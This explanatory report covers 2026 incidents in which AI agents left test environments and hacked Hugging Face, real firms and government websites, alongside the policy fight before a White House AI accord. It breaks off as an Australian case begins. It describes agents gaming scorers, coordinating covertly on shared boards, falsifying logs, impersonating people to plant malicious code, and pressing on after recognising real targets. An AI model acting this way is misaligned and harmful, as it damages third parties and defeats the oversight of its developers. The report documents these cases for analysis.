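# Warnings about rogue AI agents and calls to slow down before the White House AI accord of September 2026

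## What was argued about before the White House meeting, and by whom?

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump met executives of the leading American AI companies at the White House. Six firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a one-page voluntary pact on AI safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In the ten weeks before the signing, four of the six firms disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. The signing also followed seventeen days of open argument over whether the industry should slow down.

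The argument before the meeting was about how dangerous the newest systems had become, and just as much about whether the government or each company on its own should restrain them.

### What the words mean

The systems in dispute are AI models, which are programs that companies train on huge amounts of data to write text and computer code, answer questions and solve problems. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models, whether or not its developer has released it to the public. An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps, with little human direction. The events of 2026 alarmed people more than earlier chatbot failures did because an agent with a command line and an internet connection can try to log in to a server, which a model that only answers questions cannot do.

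Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed computer environment that the model should not be able to leave. The best-known incident of the summer began in one. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI system had, on its own, hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Ortutay (2026), in the Associated Press's *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, OpenAI said the system was running with reduced guardrails because it was supposed to be inside an isolated test environment.

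Developers use "misalignment" to mean a model acting against the intentions of the people who built or use it. It can be hard to settle whether a given incident counts. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers tell a model to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were doing roughly what the testers had told them to do, but they attacked machines the testers had not intended as targets. Industry critics blame many of the hacks on the companies' own security lapses, Ortutay notes, while others fear that agents could break away and pursue their own agenda.

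The press called all of this "rogue" behavior. A typical headline is Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). In such reports, a rogue agent is one that does what neither its developer nor its user intended or allowed. The word does not imply that the agent is conscious or hostile. It can also cover human error, as when the Associated Press put the heading "Meta's Muse goes rogue" over an incident that Meta attributed to a "misconfiguration", which had let a model under test reach the internet.

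### The people and their positions

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, started the argument on 12 September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) judges that Anthropic has perhaps the strongest focus on safety of any AI company. Kahn also points out that the work that keeps Claude from causing catastrophes makes it more reliable, and business customers pay for reliability. This helps explain why Amodei's rivals and the White House looked for a commercial motive, even if he was sincere.

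Those rivals still mostly sided with him. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis supported the call, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and the company behind the Hugging Face incident, and Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Garekar writes only that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft "indicated agreement". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry depends on, disagreed and dismissed the risks as overblown.

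Trump had favoured light regulation since his return to office in January 2025, when he revoked his predecessor's directive on AI oversight. An executive order he signed in June 2026 let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. He treated AI as a contest with China ("Whoever wins AI, wins") and called the executives' fears a hoax. Even so, in June his government banned Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks, out of concern that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that it used export-control law because the United States had no safety law written for AI.

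David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who had shaped much of the administration's AI policy, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect an established firm by burdening newer competitors. Sacks wrote on 13 September that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down by itself and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." Amodei argued that restraint by a single company would not be enough. Their disagreement on this point was more about competition than about AI. If the other laboratories carry on at full speed, a cautious firm may lose its place without making anyone much safer. Sacks replied that a firm that believes its own warnings should act on them regardless, and that the threat of lawsuits already gives it a selfish reason to do so.

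News reports give Sacks different titles. Garekar's article calls him Trump's "former AI czar", while CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* calls him the "top Trump adviser on AI". In the CBS interview, he said of the public's fears, "I think this is becoming a panic." He seems to have kept speaking for the administration's policy without holding the formal post. Trump said in September that he would appoint a new AI adviser, according to Reuters' *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026). In early October, after the accord, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

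The executives named in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* do not include two of the best-known supporters of a slowdown. Greg Brockman attended for OpenAI on the day Altman gave the keynote at the company's developer conference, and chief executive Sundar Pichai attended for Google. Musk and Amodei attended in person.

### What Amodei had asked for in January and June

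Earlier in the year, Amodei had published two long essays on the dangers of AI, but he did not ask the industry to slow down in either.

The first, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), appeared on 26 January. In it he set out five risks to civilisation, three of them about security: AI systems that develop unpredictable or misaligned goals, individuals or small groups who use AI to make biological or cyber weapons, and states that use it to build a totalitarian order. He also expected AI to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He thought AI as capable as humans at essentially everything could arrive within two years, and that systems able to build their own successors might arrive about as soon.

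His remedies were mild by comparison. Semafor summarised them as controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI, and rules requiring companies to be open about their models. It also reported that he warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his argument that China was several years behind in making advanced chips, so there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry". It also reports that he supported civil-liberties legislation and urged great caution over autonomous weapons. He proposed progressive taxation and more giving by the rich to address the economic damage.

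Amodei's forecasts warrant some caution. According to Kahn, Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be writing up to 90 per cent of software code within six to nine months. That largely came true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was around 20 to 40 per cent in January 2026, up from close to zero three years before. He was right about the direction but assumed that other companies would move as fast as his own.

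By June, Amodei wanted binding law. Until then, he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had campaigned mainly for transparency laws, such as those it had backed in California, New York and Illinois, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He had thought anything stricter premature, because legislators who do not yet know what form a danger will take are likely to write rules that burden companies and fail to address it. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, in his words, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

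The model for his new proposal was the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an airliner before it carries passengers. An independent tester would examine every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, in four areas:

- cybersecurity
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over the system
- automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers

If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wanted that power confined to the four areas, with protection against political favouritism. He left open whether a public agency or licensed private firms should do the testing. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly. He said the most powerful systems might at some point, "perhaps relatively soon", resemble nuclear material more than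 aircraft and need harsher measures, but he did not want to legislate for that yet.

An aviation-style regulator can ground a finished aircraft, but it does not tell the manufacturer how quickly to design the next one. In September Amodei shifted his focus from the release of models to the speed of their development. He said that over the summer AI had begun to accelerate the building of better AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He had thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made "little sense" at the time, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from by waiting.

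### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

By then, Anthropic and the administration were already in court over a different issue, whether a company may limit how the military uses its AI.

According to the law firm Wiley Rein, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Claude entered federal contracting in 2024, and Anthropic got its first direct Pentagon contract in 2025. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The dispute began in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous lethal weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded with two threats that seem inconsistent. He told the company that if it held out, he might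 invoke the Defense Production Act, which would mean declaring Anthropic essential to national security, or else designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of contracts.

Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", and Hegseth announced the designation. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that neither post cited any legal authority. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, but government lawyers later acknowledged in court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

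The formal letters, which Anthropic received on 4 March, were based on two statutes. Anthropic challenged each in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation of Anthropic on 26 March, along with the directives that Trump and Hegseth had posted. She read the statute as a defence against adversaries who sabotage national security systems, and doubted that it applied to an American supplier that had publicly criticised the Pentagon. She noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for over a year on the terms it now called dangerous. On 27 August she made the suspension permanent and ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*).

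The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge to the other designation, declined to suspend it on 8 April. MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026) quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September, four days before the White House meeting, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had joined the April order, dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds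 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

The two cases concern different statutes, so both rulings could stand at once, and in late September both did. Both courts may be right about what the statutes allow. Their views on retaliation are harder to reconcile. In substantially the same episode, one court saw a government making an example of a critic, and the other saw a customer with a reasonable worry about a product. Anthropic said the label had cost it billions of dollars in business and had damaged its reputation ahead of a planned stock-market listing.

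Anthropic said it refused because AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In the June essay, Amodei accepted that there was a legitimate case for using such weapons against foreign adversaries, provided that courts and senior officers could control them, but he wanted a ban on their use inside the United States.

The quarrel also complicates Sacks's advice that AI companies should be responsible on their own. Anthropic had set two limits on its own, and the government had blacklisted it for them. An official could answer that a developer may build as cautiously as it likes but may not tell the armed forces how to use what they buy. That position is coherent, but it leaves a company's voluntary safeguards secure only until an important customer objects to them.

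### Chronology, July to 29 September 2026

The dates below are when companies, courts and officials made information public. Some of the incidents happened months earlier. Google's model hacked three companies in May, and an OpenAI agent entered the Australian health-statistics portal on 18 June.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its AI system hacked Hugging Face | Ortutay |
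| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three organisations during tests | Ortutay |
| 5 August | Meta discloses that one of its models reached the internet and hacked another company | Ortutay |
| 27 August | Judge Lin permanently bars the administration's measures against Anthropic | CBS News |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower AI development | Garekar |
| 13 September | Sacks tells companies that they can slow down without anyone's permission | Garekar |
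| 14 September | Trump, by telephone to a conference in Los Angeles, calls the fears "a hoax" | Garekar |
| 17 September | A press report traces the OpenAI agents' probing of Hugging Face back to May | Claims Journal |
| 18 September | Google confirms that its Gemini model hacked three companies | Ortutay |
| 20 September | Reuters reports Trump's plan to appoint a new AI adviser | Reuters |
| 24 September | Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, reveals the intrusion into the health-statistics portal | Ortutay |
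| 25 September | OpenAI says its agents interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways | Ortutay |
| 25 September | The Washington appeals court upholds the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Reuters |
| 26 September | OpenAI announces a pause in training its most advanced models | Ortutay |
| 28 September | OpenAI delays its new model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns | Ortutay |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the accord | Basu |

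## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in summer 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of these incidents. Altman called it the most severe that OpenAI had seen (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). It is also the best documented, because OpenAI published two long accounts of it and let three outside researchers read the agents' logs.

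### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. That week, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its own models could attack software, and it had no legitimate reason to be on Hugging Face's platform. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent receives a program with a particular weakness and must use that weakness to extract a hidden piece of text called the flag.

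Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork with other agents and never meant to release. A small share ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous cyber work, to find out what the models could do without them. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

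Both restrictions had started to fail two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking whether any other agent had it. According to OpenAI's technical report, other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. In early July their traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

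The fullest count of the agents that used the board comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents on the board called the group a "swarm", the usual word for many agents working together on one goal. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part.

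OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that stealing answers was a secondary aim. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they expected the automatic scorer to check whether they had used the intended weakness and to fail them if they had not. Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. Hundreds therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and they thought Hugging Face might hold clues.

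OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have handed in their flags on the first night and received full marks.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and it posted them to the board. The next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they eventually ran commands on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and credentials for the company's cloud accounts and staff messaging system. They also copied some private test data into public datasets. One agent drafted a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the draft never reached the live product. According to OpenAI, agents also entered four accounts on four other services during the attack.

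Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and shut the agents out on 13 July. By then the attack had largely faded, because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some unrelated process ended their runs. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported.

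On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, calling it "different from anything we had handled before" (quoted in Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). OpenAI did not yet know that the attackers were its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents had by then gained administrator control of a computing cluster. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up, which led the two companies to realise they were investigating the same attack.

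The agents did little known damage compared with the access they had. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, and it describes the private data that agents took from Hugging Face as limited. That was partly luck, because agents with this much control could have deleted or altered a great deal if their search for the scorer had given them a reason to.

### Break-ins during outside evaluations

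AI companies also hire or invite outsiders to test their models, and two of those testers had incidents of their own that summer.

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had disabled the developers' cyber filters. The agents therefore did not escape, but in ten runs they used that access against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

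In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and posed as them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left public instructions that later agents found and used.

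GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. According to OpenAI (2026), the model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible and opened accounts with outside services. It also put a server holding attack code on the open internet, but there is no evidence that anyone connected to it.

AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic on 28 July and found no real-world harm. It added that harm had been only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

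Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These counts are a poor basis for ranking the two models. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and the runs were not independent because some later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind.

The second tester was Irregular, a security firm that runs evaluations for both OpenAI and Anthropic. It told the agents they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the real site and operated it with credentials it found there.

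The Hugging Face news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its models entered the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. One of these cases also involved a fictional company with a real namesake, and Irregular told OpenAI of related incidents at other laboratories in the same environment. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may well have gone wrong on the same exercise.

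Three Claude models were involved, and each behaved differently as signs accumulated that the target was real:

- **Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and carried on. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- **Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped package in a public software library. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the agent then used to go further into its network. Early on, the agent had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself back into the view that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
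- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped of its own accord once it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. The company argued that the incidents were mainly an operational failure, since the testers had given the models false information, and stressed the contrast with OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of a closed environment. This argument seems largely fair for the Irregular tests, though Opus 4.7 kept going after it had worked out the truth, and Anthropic itself warns against reading much into three such different exercises. The argument is much weaker for the AISI tests, where the testers had knowingly provided internet access and told the agents which simulated networks were in scope. An Anthropic model still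 committed most of the violations. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Even so, Anthropic's models overstepped in tests run by two separate organisations, so carelessness at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation.

It is unclear how closely these incidents resemble ordinary use, because customers do not normally get models with the cyber filters off, and commercial products add standing instructions and automatic checks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the company later reran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses. Anthropic likewise said that its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did. These are the developers' own judgements, made after the fact, but it is plausible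 that the safeguards reduce such behaviour. They offer less reassurance about the laboratories themselves, which will keep running their strongest models with reduced safeguards because they need to measure what those models can do.

### The "wiki incident"

In all the tests described so far, agents were told to attack something, which could explain why some hacked the wrong target. The case that Reuters published on 4 September suggested that similar failures may also occur when agents are given other kinds of work.

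Seetharaman and Satter (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that AI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it as a message board. Researchers from Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, found the activity in late August while searching the web for traces of unauthorised agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits, beginning in May. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

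Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the agents trading answers on a timed test. They also swapped advice on cheating, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they did. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, one agent warned the others and named a backup page. The backup page's title mentions construction wages, which suggests an ordinary research question rather than a hacking exercise.

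The evidence linking the activity to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. About half of the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The activity also stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses tied to the company, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. OpenAI confirmed the link on 5 September, in a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It referred to the "wiki incident" as one in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites". It described the episode as misalignment of a kind it had already disclosed, though what the company had told the public was in dispute.

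Calling this a hack is debatable, because anyone may edit DseWiki and the agents did not have to break in to post there. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered these attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed his description. None of the reports mentions stolen data. The practical harm was a defaced hobby site and a volunteer's wasted time, although Fortune (2026) reported within days that independent researchers had traced similar activity to other websites.

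The incident matters more for its resemblance to the Hugging Face affair, although OpenAI says the two were unrelated. In both cases, starting in May, agents that were supposed to work separately found a shared place to write and used it to help one another cheat.

### Why agents overstep

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a shortcut can score as high as a legitimate solution, and the model can learn to take the shortcut. Researchers call this reward hacking. A decade ago, OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

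This kind of training does not teach an agent to respect a blocked network connection or a missing permission unless doing so affects its score. A human employee who finds a door locked infers that somebody does not want them inside. An agent that has learned only from scores has less reason to distinguish an access restriction from a bug in its code, since both keep it from finishing its task.

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found agents learning to get around restrictions. In one case, it had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. In its notes, the agent raised a possible problem with "grading integrity" and then dismissed it. In another case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp. Its tools did not allow this, so it took control of the machine and changed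 the time. Because both attempts succeeded, training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI found that such probing became more frequent during one training run used to produce the research model.

Tasks that agents could not solve made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to end up on the board the longer OpenAI let them work. AISI saw something similar in runs it had set up so badly that agents wrongly concluded they could not solve the exercise within the rules. But AISI's agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed, so fixing broken tests would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

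Reward hacking does not explain everything that happened on the board, either. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. "Recruiters" sought out agents with little working time left and pressed them to volunteer. Others stopped working on their tasks and collected credentials for the group. An agent trying only to raise its own score would have no obvious reason to do any of this. OpenAI attributes the behavior to having trained its models to work in teams, which it says led them to cooperate with agents they should not have cooperated with.

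The agents also judged poorly who was entitled to give them orders. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main assault quickly joined in. A few refused, including one that described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical" and took no further part.

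### Behaviour and motive

The agents' actions are reasonably well established, since server logs, message archives and the victims' investigations overlap. It is harder to know why they acted. The main evidence is the "chain of thought", the text a model writes while it works through a problem. When investigators report that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are usually interpreting that text.

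Many agents in the Hugging Face attack noted that the target lay outside their task and went ahead, so ignorance does not excuse the attack. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the scorer worked. Some also falsified parts of their own activity logs. Their concealment was aimed at the scorer, and in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Anthropic saw no sign in its six runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

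These findings deserve some trust, but less than those about behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company defined the period of study. There was so much text that they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it may have described the agents too charitably. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All of those they found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such researchers also depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access.

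Outside observers have gone further than this evidence allows. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who read some of the wiki messages for Reuters, compared them to an underground network "hell-bent on achieving a task or mission". The messages do read that way, but they could have come from agents that were only trying to pass a test. Agents with such a narrow aim can still do harm. The agent in the AISI test deceived real people without being told to, apparently just to finish its exercise.

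The distinction matters most for predicting how such a model would behave elsewhere. If the agents were only pursuing high scores, better grading and solvable tests should remove much of the danger. If training has also given them a more general tendency to gather access or to follow whichever agent sounds in charge, that tendency should also appear in unscored work. The obvious test would be to observe the research model in other situations, but OpenAI had closed off access to it after the attack, and the outside investigators never got to run it.

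## What did OpenAI's agents do to government websites and health data?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test, but those that reached government websites that summer were mostly looking things up. Where investigators have established the task, it was an ordinary research question, about school counsellors in one case and medical spending in another. Some of these agents still tried to break in, and one succeeded in Australia.

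These cases weaken the hope that agents hack only in tests designed to involve hacking. OpenAI was training or evaluating the agents at the time, so the cases do not show how they would behave in unscored work. The known harm was small, and neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers have found that an agent took anyone's personal records from a government.

### The Education Department

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, revealed the most serious American case. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the Education Department's Civil Rights Data Collection, a public database of statistics about American schools. The requests included a rudimentary hacking attempt, which failed.

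The researchers could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning, so they inferred the task from the requests. The figures the agents sought match a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of web-search problems that Google published for testing AI models. The question is which of four states (South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia) had the most school counsellors in the 2017–18 school year relative to the number of students whom schools had reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying.

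In principle, eight published figures would answer that question, two for each state. Some of the large excess may come from developers running many copies of a model on the same problem during training and testing. Transluce also saw agents using trial and error to find which database entries held the right year. The answer was on a public website, and the agents could reach it without bypassing any barriers.

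The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is good but circumstantial. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6 per cent of those used the search settings that the DeepSearchQA question calls for. This match is stronger evidence of what the agents were doing than of who ran them, because DeepSearchQA is public and another developer could have used it. The Associated Press cautiously described the agents as "appearing to originate from OpenAI" in a story that NPR published as *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's report.

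Transluce told the department about the attempt on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. A spokesperson replied the same day that the department's reviews had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases".

### The Census Bureau and the SEC

OpenAI disclosed two other federal cases itself, also on 25 September. In both, by its account, the agents read information that was already public.

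The first involved the Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department. *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents read Census data with publicly available developer keys. A developer key is a code that a program sends when it requests data from a site. OpenAI found no evidence of improper access to Census accounts. The use of the keys is still questionable, because if they belonged to other people, the agents were using someone else's identity to get data they could probably have gotten under their own.

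The second involved the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and publishes companies' filings. Agents read public information on two of its websites. OpenAI said it found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, no changes to the agency's data or systems, and no sign of a compromise or a vulnerability.

Agents also posted public SEC information elsewhere online. OpenAI calls agents' posting on other people's sites "agent spam". *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) explains that such posts may alter the information on a site and leave its owner to clean up. In the wiki incident, agents posted material for other agents to use. They may have posted the SEC information for the same reason, although OpenAI has not said so.

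OpenAI described the tasks only in general terms. It said most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research in which agents used government sites as authoritative sources. It added that notifying an organisation does not necessarily mean a security incident took place, because the notice may concern a design issue or a weakness the organisation might want to fix.

Both OpenAI and Transluce have some claim to the discovery. OpenAI presented the cases as findings from the review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Transluce said it had found data on the open web with new details about activity OpenAI had already identified, and had reported those details to the company.

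### How the New York Times told it

The New York Times published its own account the same day, covering all three agencies, whereas OpenAI's disclosure covered only the SEC and the Census Bureau. The Irish Times reprinted it as *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), with a summary stressing that the incidents "took place without company’s knowledge". Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026) relayed the report in stronger terms, saying that agents had "tampered with" the three agencies' websites and that OpenAI did not find out until much later.

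The two accounts are compatible on timing, because if OpenAI found the activity in a later review, it did not know about it when it happened. Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

The accounts differ more over how bad the conduct was. "Tampered" seems too strong for the SEC and the Census Bureau, where nobody has shown that an agent altered anything, although the detailed denials about the SEC come from OpenAI itself. The Associated Press story's description of agents interacting with websites in "unexpected ways" is too mild for the Education Department, because the agents tried to hack its site. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, distinguishes between the cases. DiMolfetta also notes that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents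 might intrude on government systems without anyone intending it.

### Other government sites, and American health data

Transluce found traces of agents on many more government websites, including those of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and state agencies in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. The agents probed these sites aggressively, used them in ways their owners had not intended, and sometimes broke explicit rules on use, but did not hack them. Transluce says some of this activity is not clearly attributable to OpenAI.

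Although the CDC, the national public health agency, is on the list, there is no evidence that agents obtained any American health data that was not already public. Cable and colleagues found no case of an agent gaining access to non-public information at the CDC or any other site in their data. Their data came from records of agents' requests kept by two public web services, one of them a Portuguese web archive, so they could not see activity that went by another route. OpenAI's wider review was also unfinished at the end of September. A breach could therefore have gone undetected.

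Unidentified AI agents tried to hack Canada's national library and archive, apparently without success. On 28 May and 9 June they sent 899 requests to its collection search, 13 of which contained an attack. They seem to have been looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Transluce does not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though these agents behaved much like the ones it does attribute to the company and were active around the same time.

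### The Medicare statistics portal in Australia

The health data that an OpenAI agent reached without permission was Australian. Australia's national health insurance system is called Medicare, like the American federal programme that mainly serves older people, but the agent had nothing to do with the American programme.

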